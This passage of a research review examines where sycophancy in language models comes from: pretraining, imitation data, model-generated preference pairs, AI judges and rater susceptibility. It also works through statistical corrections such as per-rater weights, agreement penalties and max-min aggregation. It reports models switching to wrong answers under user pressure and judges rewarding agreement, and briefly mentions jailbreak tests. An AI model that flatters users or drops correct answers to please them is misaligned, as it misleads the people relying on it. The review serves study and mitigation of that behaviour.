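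Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the same kind of hidden change across 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. Disagreement usually caused more reversals than the neutral remark did, even before the model had been trained on example answers or preferences. Between pretraining and the finished model, this difference typically changed by about 11 percentage points, rising in some models and falling in others.

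Preference training changed the overall amount of sycophancy little, but it had a larger effect on which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict how much each question would sway the finished model, after allowing for how it behaved without pressure. For the standard version of OLMo 3, predicting from the checkpoint trained on example answers removed 53 per cent of the remaining error, and predicting from the preference-trained checkpoint removed 92 per cent. A later checkpoint will naturally resemble the finished model more closely, but the difference shows that preference training changed where the model was sycophantic.

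Susceptible raters could have influenced a model even if preference training left its overall rate of sycophancy unchanged. In the earlier pool with a susceptible fifth, moderate optimisation lowered agreement with false claims only from 30 to 27 per cent. If the susceptible fifth had chosen like everyone else, agreement would have fallen to 3 per cent. Their choices therefore raised agreement by 24 points, but the majority's preference for correction offset the increase. To measure this kind of effect in a real model, researchers would have to retrain it without those raters' choices.

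### Sycophancy before preference training

SycEval probably overstates how sycophantic pretrained models are, because it doesn't measure how often they change their answers for no reason. In Huang and Cai's experiment, OLMo 3 at the end of its first pretraining stage reversed 46 per cent of verdicts after a neutral remark.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish how much a user's claim moves a model and how firmly the model already held its answer. They used multiple-choice questions and measured the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the one the user suggests. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the claim moves the log-odds by at least that lead. If a claim moves two models by 2 points, the one with a lead of 1 will switch and the one with a lead of 3 won't,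 though both respond equally to the claim. Later training makes models hold their answers more firmly, so they may switch less often even if they give the user's claim just as much weight.

Across 13 checkpoints from five lines of models, Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every pretrained model moved towards a claim that appeared alongside the question, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Models could learn this just by predicting human writing, in which experts are more often right. Pretrained models rarely dropped an answer when the user merely replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every checkpoint with further training dropped its answer more often, including those whose further training used only example answers.

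This may partly explain why pretrained models did so badly on SycEval. Half of its challenges come before the question, so they resemble the claims that already sway pretrained models. Every challenge also names a wrong answer, which the model can copy.

The older evidence was also mixed. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Researchers nevertheless often cite that paper when they attribute sycophancy to later training. Yao and colleagues also describe two conflicting results from 2023. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's largest pretrained PaLM models, and fine-tuning on instructions increased it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran part of the Perez test on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

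### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data taught the models to be sycophantic. For each of 450 questions from the opinion test, they took the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) for the answer that agreed with the user and subtracted those for the answer that disagreed. The average difference gave a "direction" associated with sycophancy. They then measured how far the activations for each piece of training data lay in that direction.

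Example answers and preference data had similar average scores, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family also consisted of example answers. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy when they are trained on example answers.

This inference depends on the direction representing sycophancy, and the evidence for that is mixed. When the researchers added the direction to the models' activations, SmolLM3's sycophancy rose from 23 to 50 on a 100-point scale and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42. But OLMo 3's barely changed when they added it at the layer they used to score its data. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset also consists of math word problems, which have no obvious connection to sycophancy. The researchers noticed that high-scoring text often contained cheerful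 words and named people, so the direction may partly reflect those.

A more basic problem with comparing volumes is that a model imitates example answers, whereas preference training teaches it the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one. A preference dataset could therefore contain little sycophancy on average and still push a model towards it. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher in the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. If that direction represents sycophancy, as Yang and colleagues think, the preference data favoured sycophancy at least slightly.

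### Whose preferences these models learned

*Don't Blame The Preferences* offers little evidence about human raters, because machines chose most or all of the preferred answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain how developers made the data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged the answers. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers automatically preferred the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, to the one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer. SmolLM3's developers used a version of the Tülu 3 data.

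Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies that people had written and voted on. The more popular reply scored higher in the sycophancy direction in only 52 to 53 per cent of pairs, which is a very weak preference. The voters were mostly onlookers rather than the person asking.

Human preferences may also have influenced these small models before their own preference training. Commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the example answers. If raters made the commercial models more sycophantic, the small models could have learned it by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this, because the companies don't publish their training recipes. Their finding that the small models were sycophantic before preference training therefore doesn't rule out human raters as a cause.

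Applying these results to a chatbot that learns from its own users would be a mistake. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which user ratings were one of several changes, shows that a late stage of training can greatly affect sycophancy, even if it usually has little effect in small models trained on machine-generated preferences.

### How neutral preferences can produce sycophancy

Preference training can make a model much more sycophantic even when the data favours correcting users. Blank and colleagues asked OLMo 3 1,000 questions that it answered correctly, then challenged it in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Try again." It switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points in the same model on SycEval. SycEval's challenges supply a wrong answer, often with invented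 evidence, and the model already gave in to most of them before preference training. The measured effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on the test.

The increase didn't come from examples of models giving in to users. Only 11 of about 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed sycophantic agreement. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was preferred 10.6 per cent of the time. A pooled reward fitted to such pairs should favour correcting the premise.

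Blank and colleagues trace the problem to the two models that wrote the answers. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the data is

reward = ln(probability that the first model writes the answer / probability that the second model writes it)

This formula rewards anything the first model does more often than the second, whether or not it improves the answer. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the reward for giving in is ln 22.5, or about 3.1. The training data contained almost no challenges, so OLMo 3 must have picked up the tendency to give in from subtler differences between the two models' ordinary answers.

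OLMo 3 gave in to 35 per cent of challenges when it was trained to prefer Qwen3-32B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's, and to 0.6 per cent when the preference labels were reversed. Across 15 versions of OLMo 3 trained on answers from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in how sycophantic OLMo 3 became. Removing the 60,000 pairs of answers that seemed most responsible made little difference, which suggests that many examples across the whole dataset each contributed a little.

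Human raters could produce the same effect without liking flattery. If they chose the better-written answer, and the model that writes better was also more sycophantic, their choices would teach sycophancy even though no single choice would look biased. This is a realistic possibility, because larger models were often more sycophantic in the families that Blank and colleagues tested. Mixing answers from many models seems to help. Preference training on Tülu 3's original data, which came from a varied pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

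### Do AI judges like agreement?

Many developers now have an AI judge score answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meaning rubrics could make a model more sycophantic. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics encouraged it anyway. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposing rubric, such as one that favoured willingness to disagree.

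They then trained copies of a small Llama model, using one rubric for each copy. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposing rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points before rounding. Training with a judge that used a neutral rubric gave a rate of 37.9 per cent, so about two-thirds of the difference came from emphasising the values. The difference was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so longer training might have widened it.

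The researchers had selected values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, from a list of about 3,600. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that rubrics can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do.

An AI judge can also reward sycophancy even when its instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three models rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which opposes sycophancy. They scored each answer on 89 behaviours and estimated how much weight each carried in the rankings. To score sycophancy, they checked whether the answer changed when they removed the user's opinion from the prompt.

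Sycophancy had a positive weight in the rankings by Gemma 3 12B, a weight near zero for Qwen3 14B and a negative one for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's rankings therefore rewarded sycophancy despite the constitution's instruction to avoid it. As in the regression by Sharma and colleagues, a positive weight doesn't prove that sycophancy itself raised an answer's ranking, because sycophantic answers may have shared some other quality that the scores didn't measure. Because the weight was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could change it. When they penalised sycophancy more heavily, all three models became less likely to rate the same piece of writing higher just because the user liked it.

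AI judges may have picked up a bias toward agreement from people, since they learn from human writing and often from human preferences. The three judges weighted agreement differently, which suggests that this bias isn't inevitable, but their training differed in too many ways to identify the cause. Some of the sycophancy in these experiments also came more directly from the models' own training process. Claude Opus treated social harmony as a reason not to correct people, and Blank and colleagues produced sycophancy by automatically preferring one model's answers to another's. But human raters may have helped shape both Claude Opus and Qwen3-32B, so even these cases don't rule out an earlier human influence.

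A more direct test would have a judge evaluate the same mixed pairs before and after preference training on human choices. If it favoured agreement only after training, it probably learned this from the raters. Researchers could then retrain the judge without the most susceptible raters' choices to see whether those raters were responsible.

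## Estimating and correcting for each rater's susceptibility

A developer who suspects that flattery has distorted raters' choices can try to keep one reward for everyone and subtract what flattery added to it. Suitable statistical models exist if the data record who made each choice. However, ordinary choices show how much raters differ in their taste for agreement but not how strong that taste is on average, and a correction has to remove the average too.

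### A choice model with a weight for each rater

The simplest rater-level model adds one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that rater i chooses A over B = q(A) − q(B) + wᵢ × (a(A) − a(B))

Here q is an answer's quality, which all raters are assumed to judge alike, and a is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is rater i's susceptibility. If both answers agree with the user, the last term is zero. If only one does, the term adds wᵢ to the log-odds that the rater prefers that answer. After fitting the model, the developer trains the chatbot on q alone.

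In the earlier pool, the susceptible fifth of raters had log-odds of 3 for the agreeing answer, and the others had −0.5. Suppose the correcting answer is better by one point of quality. The weights are then 4 for the susceptible raters and 0.5 for the others, and they average 1.2 across the pool. The table shows how three possible rewards would change a model that initially agrees with 30 per cent of false claims, when the strength of optimisation, k, is 5.

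| Reward | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | −0.03 | 27% |
| Every rater given the average weight | 0.20 | 54% |
| Every weight set to zero | −1.00 | Under 1% |

Giving every rater the average weight removes the differences between them but makes the model more sycophantic, because the pooled reward had limited the influence of the extreme raters. Only removing the weights solves the problem.

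The one-point advantage was an assumption that these choices can't confirm, because they would fit equally well if the two answers were equally good and the weights were 3 and −0.5. In general, a developer can add any number to every rater's weight, subtract it from the quality of every agreeing answer, and get the same probabilities, so finding the average weight requires information beyond the choices.

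### Separating flattery from false belief and warmth

A rater who picks the agreeing caption about the Great Wall may like agreement, believe the claim or find that caption friendlier. Using claims with known answers helps rule out false belief, since a short quiz can show whether the rater knows the wall is invisible from the Moon. But the quiz doesn't show how much better the correcting caption is, because an accurate caption can still be badly written.

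Presenting opposite stances on the same claim is more informative. The rater sees the same two answers twice, once addressed to a user who believes the wall is visible and once to a user who doubts it. The answers' quality doesn't change, but the one that agrees with the first user contradicts the second. Half the difference between the two log-odds is therefore the weight the rater gives to agreement with the user, and half their sum is the rater's view of the answers themselves. The table shows three hypothetical raters.

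| Rater | Log-odds for "visible" when the user believes it | When the user doubts it | Weight on agreement | View of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes agreement | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Shares the false belief | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This method measures each weight in absolute terms, so it also gives the average. It assumes that an answer is equally useful to both users. If a correction is more useful to the user who needs it, the method will somewhat underestimate the taste for agreement. The answers must also read naturally in both conversations, so neither answer can open with "You're right".

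Warmth is harder to separate because it often accompanies agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes rewriting human-written answers to be more receptive, for instance by first showing that the writer had listened. Almost every rewritten answer counted as validating or more positive on a measure of social sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic. A rater who values being heard could therefore be mistaken for one who values flattery.

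To distinguish a preference for agreement from a preference for warmth, researchers could write warm and plain versions of both the agreement and the correction, and add a second weight to the model for warmth. A rater who picks a warm correction over a plain agreement, and a warm agreement over a plain correction, mainly values warmth.

The experiment suggested earlier, in which raters judge answers to claims presented as their own or a stranger's, would show whether it matters who receives the flattery. If each rater judges both kinds, giving agreement more weight when the claim is presented as their own suggests that they enjoy being agreed with. Still giving it a lot of weight when the claim is a stranger's looks more like kindness to users. Claims should be labeled as the rater's or a stranger's at random, because people may care more about topics they would choose to write about.

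### How many choices each estimate needs

If a rater judges n mixed pairs and chooses agreement with probability p, the standard error of their log-odds is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). When p is near 0.5, this is about 2/√n, or 0.45 for 20 pairs and 0.20 for 100. The error grows as p approaches 0 or 1, so for a rater who chooses agreement 90 per cent of the time, 20 pairs give a standard error of about 0.75.

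The method with opposite stances needs no more choices than this if the rater divides them equally between the two users. But comparing a rater's weight as an author with their weight as an onlooker doubles the standard error, so reducing it to 0.20 takes about 400 choices. Few raters in public datasets have judged even 100 mixed pairs, so developers would have to collect these choices deliberately.

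Partial pooling makes better use of small samples. It moves each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters, and moves it further when there is less data about that rater. The share of the rater's own estimate that it keeps is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the true variance of the weights across raters and V is the squared standard error for this rater. Suppose τ² is 0.25, the average log-odds on comparable pairs is 0.20, and a rater chooses agreement in 13 of 20 pairs, for log-odds of 0.62. V is about 0.20, so the estimate keeps 56 per cent of the rater's own figure and becomes 0.43. If the rater had chosen agreement in 65 of 100 pairs, it would be 0.56. Someone who looks highly susceptible after a handful of choices therefore has little effect on the correction.

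Researchers can learn how widely raters differ without measuring any one of them accurately. If 1,000 raters each judged 20 comparable pairs, chance alone would give their estimated log-odds of choosing agreement a variance of about 0.20. A true variance of 0.25 between raters would raise the total to 0.45, with an uncertainty of only about 0.02. Researchers could therefore use 20,000 choices to test whether people differ substantially in how often they choose agreement, and use opposite stances to find how much of that difference is due to susceptibility.

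The data must record who made each choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons between two answers can't reveal hidden types of annotator, and that researchers need rankings of three or more. Recording raters' identities should help similarly, because several choices by one person show which preferences go together.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on 1,394 raters in PRISM, who had scored answers from 0 to 100. He used formulas to predict raters' scores from those of a shared reward model. The typical error fell from 25.5 points with one formula for everybody to 23.7 with a separate formula for each rater, and to 23.3 with partial pooling. Raters' backgrounds were a poor guide to their formulas, since of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was reliably related to them, and it explained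 about 2 per cent of the variation in one part of the formulas.

This is evidence that partial pooling works on real raters, but it wouldn't reduce sycophancy. Much of the improvement came from adjusting for how generously each rater scores in general, which doesn't affect a choice between two answers. The reward model still predicted 68.3 per cent of choices correctly. The formula would need a term for agreement to affect sycophancy.

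### Weighting raters by reliability

Older methods, of which Crowd-BT (Chen et al., 2013) is the best known, give each rater a single measure of reliability. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova et al., 2019) introduced FactorBT, which also models how irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen, can sway a rater. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) presents a current method, BoRaEM.

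In the table, D is the difference in quality between A and B, and x is the difference in an irrelevant feature.

| Method | Probability that rater i chooses A |
|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | ηᵢσ(D) + (1 − ηᵢ)σ(−D) |
| FactorBT | gᵢσ(D) + (1 − gᵢ)σ(bᵢx) |
| BoRaEM | σ(βᵢD) |

In Crowd-BT, η is 1 for a reliable rater, 0.5 for one who chooses at random and 0 for one who systematically picks the worse item. BoRaEM's β has the same meaning on a scale from 1 to −1. Unlike BoRaEM, Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to set its starting values.

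The gains on real data are small. In Shejole and colleagues' test on 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older, plain Bradley-Terry ordered 79.0 per cent of pairs correctly and BoRaEM 79.2 per cent. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of texts, the figures were 68.0 and 69.6 per cent, and Crowd-BT reached 70.0. BoRaEM had a much larger advantage when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44 per cent of all workers.

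Spammers are a different problem from flattery. If every rater chooses agreement in 60 per cent of mixed pairs, they all look equally reliable, and weighting them by reliability leaves the reward gap at 0.41. Weighting can even widen the gap if only a minority resists flattery. Suppose four-fifths of raters have log-odds of 0.5 for the agreeing answer and a careful fifth have log-odds of −2. The pooled gap is 0.09. A method that scored raters by how often they matched the majority on these pairs would rate the careful ones as unreliable, and discarding their choices would raise the gap to 0.50.

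Which group is right can't be determined from the formulas alone, because in both Crowd-BT and BoRaEM, reversing every quality score and swapping reliable raters with contrary ones leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Deciding requires something more, such as questions with known answers or an assumption that most raters are reliable. That assumption is reasonable for judging ages but not for a bias that most people may share.

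Reliability weighting would help more if only a minority of raters liked agreement, but it is crude because it gives each rater one overall weight. Someone may judge code very well and still enjoy flattery. If most comparisons are about code, that rater will keep nearly full weight. If most are mixed pairs, the method will also discount what the rater knows about code. Bugakova and colleagues note that Crowd-BT treats biased workers as random and so gets no information from their biased answers.

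FactorBT comes closer to what is needed, since agreement could serve as the irrelevant feature. In one test, workers on a platform owned by Yandex compared Google's first page of search results with Yandex's fifth. As the researchers added simulated workers who always chose the left-hand page, only FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry kept ranking Google higher. But a developer can put any answer on the left, whereas an answer to a false claim can't both agree with the user and correct them, so separating agreement from quality would still require something like opposite stances.

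### When susceptibility changes during a shift

Giving each rater a single weight also assumes that the rater's susceptibility stays the same. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress makes raters favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet. The evidence of stress comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Some moderators may move on to comparing answers, and that work can also include prompts about abuse or self-harm.

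In the paper's worked example, stress affects 20 per cent of choices and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer. If they would otherwise have picked it half the time, the overall rate rises to 53 per cent and the difference in reward rises by 0.12. With k at 5, that would nearly double the odds of the model giving the validating answer. Recruiting more raters under the same conditions wouldn't help, because the errors all favour the validating answer.

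Drift of this kind could look like a lasting difference between people. A rater whose weight rises from 0.2 to 1.0 over a shift has about the same average as one who stays at 0.6. Raters who work longer shifts may therefore appear more susceptible by nature. Developers could check for this by spreading mixed pairs randomly through the day and repeating some of them in later sessions. If the weight rises within each shift and drops back overnight, that would suggest working conditions are the cause, and shorter shifts would be a better remedy than a statistical correction.

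### Penalising agreement directly

A developer can also correct the reward without knowing who made any of the choices. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false claim:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. To set λ, take the starting model's agreeing answers and average e^(k × reward) over them. Call this M₁, and let M₀ be the same average for its other answers. Then

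λ = (1/k) × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative

They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it from agreeing more often than the starting model. If the reward depends only on agreement, λ equals the reward gap. With a gap of 0.20, the model in the earlier example would stay at 30 per cent agreement instead of rising to 54 per cent. The penalty doesn't reduce the original 30 per cent, which matters if much of the sycophancy exists before preference training.

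Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false claims. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement, and the developer must also know which claims are false. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer accepts a premise without comment. Suppose the starting model agrees in 30 per cent of its answers and the detector misses a fifth of these, or 6 percentage points. With a reward gap of 0.20, a penalty of 1 and k at 5, overall agreement falls to 19 per cent. But the detector misses nearly all of the agreement that remains, and undetected agreement has tripled. Tests that used the same detector would find almost no sycophancy.

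Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty themselves. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward and picking the best of several answers.

Gaebler and colleagues also trained models on answers chosen with their sycophancy penalty. The training answers were poems and mathematical solutions, but the models' ratings of arguments also came to depend less on whether the user liked the text. Some bias remained, partly because of errors in detecting sycophancy. Changing the penalty had little effect on general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions, although some trained models scored below the originals. The models learned from a fixed set of answers, so they had little opportunity to find new ways around the detector.

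Other researchers try to make the reward model itself ignore agreement. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes training data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers. When that link no longer held, an ordinary reward model's worst accuracy was 47 per cent, slightly below chance. A method designed to separate the phrase from the answer's content did better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports similar success after adding a sycophantic phrase to part of a public preference dataset. Both papers tested stock phrases, which are much easier to isolate than an answer that implicitly accepts a user's premise.

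### Changing the data or the instructions

Rebalancing can help when a reward model has wrongly generalised from deserved agreement. Suppose 90 per cent of users' claims are true, and raters choose agreement 80 per cent of the time for true claims and 40 per cent for false ones. If the reward model couldn't tell true claims from false ones, agreement would win 76 per cent of comparisons and the model would learn a reward gap of 1.15 in favour of agreement. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the gap would fall to 0.41, but the model would also reward deserved agreement less. If raters instead chose agreement for 60 per cent of false claims, adding more of those pairs would reinforce the bias.

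Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and reweighting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is to criticism, and what the claim is about. They also suggest recruiting more representative annotators and offering them more varied answers. They didn't test whether either change makes a trained model less sycophantic.

Developers can instead construct the training pairs themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding unwanted features, such as jargon, vagueness or sycophancy, to rejected answers and then training reward models to prefer the original chosen answers. This greatly reduced the models' overall preference for such features. But for sycophancy, the mismatch with human preferences rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the original models already favoured sycophancy less than people did and the training widened the gap. The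 larger mismatch may be acceptable, since people's choices are a poor standard if people reward flattery too much. However, the correction could also make a model reluctant to agree when the user is right.

Changing raters' instructions is probably the cheapest option. Swann's experiment suggests that asking people to consider accuracy first may weaken the effect of praise. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, rewording the rubrics for an AI judge changed inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Neither result shows how much human raters would change their choices on mixed pairs. A developer could find out by instructing a random half of the raters to check the user's claim before reading the answers.

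### What would work if raters were all alike

If every rater were equally susceptible to flattery, reliability weighting would achieve nothing, but the other corrections would still be useful.

| Correction | Needs rater identities | Can reduce a bias that all raters share |
|---|---|---|
| Giving every rater the average weight | Yes | No |
| Reliability weighting | Yes | No |
| Removing weights measured with opposite stances | Only if raters differ | Yes |
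| Agreement penalty | No | Yes, with a reliable detector |
| Rebalancing existing choices | No | Only if the reward model overgeneralises |
| Constructed training pairs | No | Yes |
| Changed instructions | No | Possibly |

Measuring a shared bias would also take fewer choices. About 400 anonymous choices with opposite stances would be enough to estimate a common weight with a standard error of 0.10, whereas measuring 1,000 raters individually to within 0.20 would take 100,000. If raters differ, the pooled estimate will usually be too low, because pooling limits the influence of extreme raters. It would still be a sensible first step, since a clearly positive result would justify a correction for everyone before anyone identified the most susceptible raters.

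## Keeping separate rewards for different raters

The corrections described so far all produce one reward for everyone. A developer can instead keep a disaggregated reward, meaning two or more rewards for different raters or groups. Most researchers who do this want to stop a majority from outvoting a minority. But the developer still needs a rule for turning several rewards into one answer, and that rule affects sycophancy far more than keeping the rewards separate does.

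### How the methods preserve disagreement

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for classifying toxic comments, not for training chatbots. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a model to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment, based on its text, the person's earlier ratings and their background. Whoever runs the classifier then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that make-up, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and returns the median of those averages. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

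Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only anonymous choices between answers. It learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagree. The developer can then pick the answer with the best average score or, more cautiously, the one with the highest score near the bottom of its range.

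They tested the cautious rule on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The training data mixed choices about helpfulness with choices about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. Comparing the 1st percentile of each range reduced this to 13 per cent in the better of two versions, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

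In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) tailor a reward model to each person using a few of their choices. One network turns those choices into a short list of numbers that describes the person's tastes, and the reward model uses these numbers to score each answer. A new user responds to two to eight survey questions, and the system then chooses answers using the reward for those tastes.

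The researchers tested this on simulated raters who valued either helpfulness or honesty, using pairs of answers on which the two kinds of rater disagreed. A small reward model predicted 75 per cent of choices, while a pooled reward predicted 50 per cent. With four kinds of rater, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. The researchers also trained simulated robots on personal rewards, but their language experiments tested only how well the reward models predicted choices.

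A few questions can be enough to identify a susceptible user if people differ greatly. In the earlier pool, where a fifth of raters are susceptible, those raters choose the agreeing answer in 95 per cent of mixed pairs and the others choose it in 38 per cent. If a new user chooses the agreeing answer in four mixed pairs out of four, the probability that they are susceptible rises from 20 to 91 per cent. Real differences are probably smaller and would take more questions to detect.

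Max-min training keeps a separate reward model for each group of raters. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. They then refit each reward model to its raters and repeat both steps until the groups settle. They train one language model for everybody, repeatedly checking which group has the lowest average reward and adjusting the model in that group's favour.

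In one of their tests, 80 per cent of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced reviews that were positive but not short, while max-min training produced reviews that were both. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the model trained on a pooled reward beat the original model only 45 per cent of the time by the minority's standards. The max-min model beat the original 60 per cent of the time by those standards, and also did slightly better than the pooled-reward model by the majority's.

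These groups' wishes were largely compatible, since a review can be both positive and short. But a response can't both agree with a false claim and correct it, so a rule for combining rewards has to favour the raters who want one over those who want the other.

### The same raters under different rules

Suppose a developer has learned every rater's exact log-odds for the agreeing answer. The table applies several rules to two pools of raters. In one, a fifth of raters strongly like agreement (log-odds of 3) and the rest lean towards correction (−0.5). In the other, a fifth have log-odds of −3 and the rest have 0.5. As before, the starting model agrees with 30 per cent of false claims and the strength of optimisation, k, is 5.

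| Rule | Agreement when a fifth strongly like it | Agreement when a fifth strongly dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Average the raters' log-odds | 54% | 14% |
| Take the median of random twelve-person juries | 39% | 22% |
| Pool the choices | 27% | 33% |
| Follow the median rater | 3% | 84% |
| Serve each user their own reward | 23% overall | 67% overall |

Raters' preferences are the same throughout each column, yet agreement in the first pool ranges from 3 to 54 per cent. Averaging gives full weight to how strongly raters feel, so a few raters who strongly prefer flattery can outweigh everyone else. Following the median rater ignores strength of feeling, which works very well against a susceptible minority but very badly when the majority mildly likes agreement. A developer therefore can't choose the safest rule without knowing who the extreme raters are.

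Using each user's own reward gives the second-lowest average agreement in the first pool, but that average is misleading because it combines nearly 100 per cent agreement for the susceptible fifth of users with 3 per cent for everyone else. The same split appeared when a model could recognise susceptible users, but here the developer has built it in deliberately.

The jury's result depends on who is on it. A typical random jury from the first pool has two susceptible members. With only one, agreement would fall from 39 to 13 per cent, and with three it would rise to 74 per cent. Gordon's system lets people choose jurors by characteristics such as gender, education and politics, but nobody has shown that these predict susceptibility to flattery. A developer who wanted fewer susceptible jurors would have to measure susceptibility directly.

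### Why protecting the worst-off group can protect flattery

The table omits max-min training because its result depends on where each group's reward scale starts, which can't be determined from raters' choices. As Poddar and colleagues point out, scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. This is harmless with a pooled reward, but a max-min rule compares one group's score with another's.

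The next table applies max-min training to the pool in which a fifth of raters strongly like agreement.

| What counts as a score of zero for each group | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| The answer it likes less | 14% |
| The starting model's average performance | 30% |
| The answer it likes more | 86% |

In the top row, the susceptible group gains 3 points from agreement and the other group gains 0.5 from correction. If the model agrees with a share *a* of false claims, the groups average 3*a* and 0.5(1 − *a*) points. The lower of these scores is highest when the two are equal, at *a* = 1/7. In the bottom row, the susceptible group loses 3 points when the model corrects it, and the other group loses 0.5 when the model agrees. The susceptible group is worse off until the model agrees with six-sevenths of false claims.

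The size of the groups doesn't affect these results. If only one rater in a hundred were susceptible, the model would agree just as often, as long as the method identified those raters as a separate group. This makes max-min rules attractive for minorities with a serious need, such as the poorer students who wanted to hear about the Pell Grant. But the rule treats all low-scoring groups alike, whether they lack information or praise.

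Putting everyone on a common scale doesn't remove the problem. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the answer's average chance of beating other answers, which puts all scores between 0 and 1. In this example, max-min training on those scores would give 50 per cent agreement. Averaging them would give 28 per cent, nearly the same as pooling, because the average is again the Borda count.

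The cautious rule in distributional preference learning has a similar weakness. If susceptible raters differ from the others only in how much they enjoy agreement, the agreeing answer has a wide range of scores, and judging it by the bottom of that range reduces agreement to 3 per cent. If they differ only in how much they resent correction, the correcting answer has the wide range, and the same rule raises agreement to nearly 100 per cent. The second case is realistic, because the two self-esteem groups in Swann's experiment differed in how much they liked the evaluator after criticism, but not after praise. Comparing both answers with a neutral third one could help distinguish the two cases.

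A max-min rule would do less harm if the model could please the susceptible group in some way other than agreeing with them. If they like agreement partly for its warmth, a warm correction would raise their score without misleading them.

### Newer methods for groups

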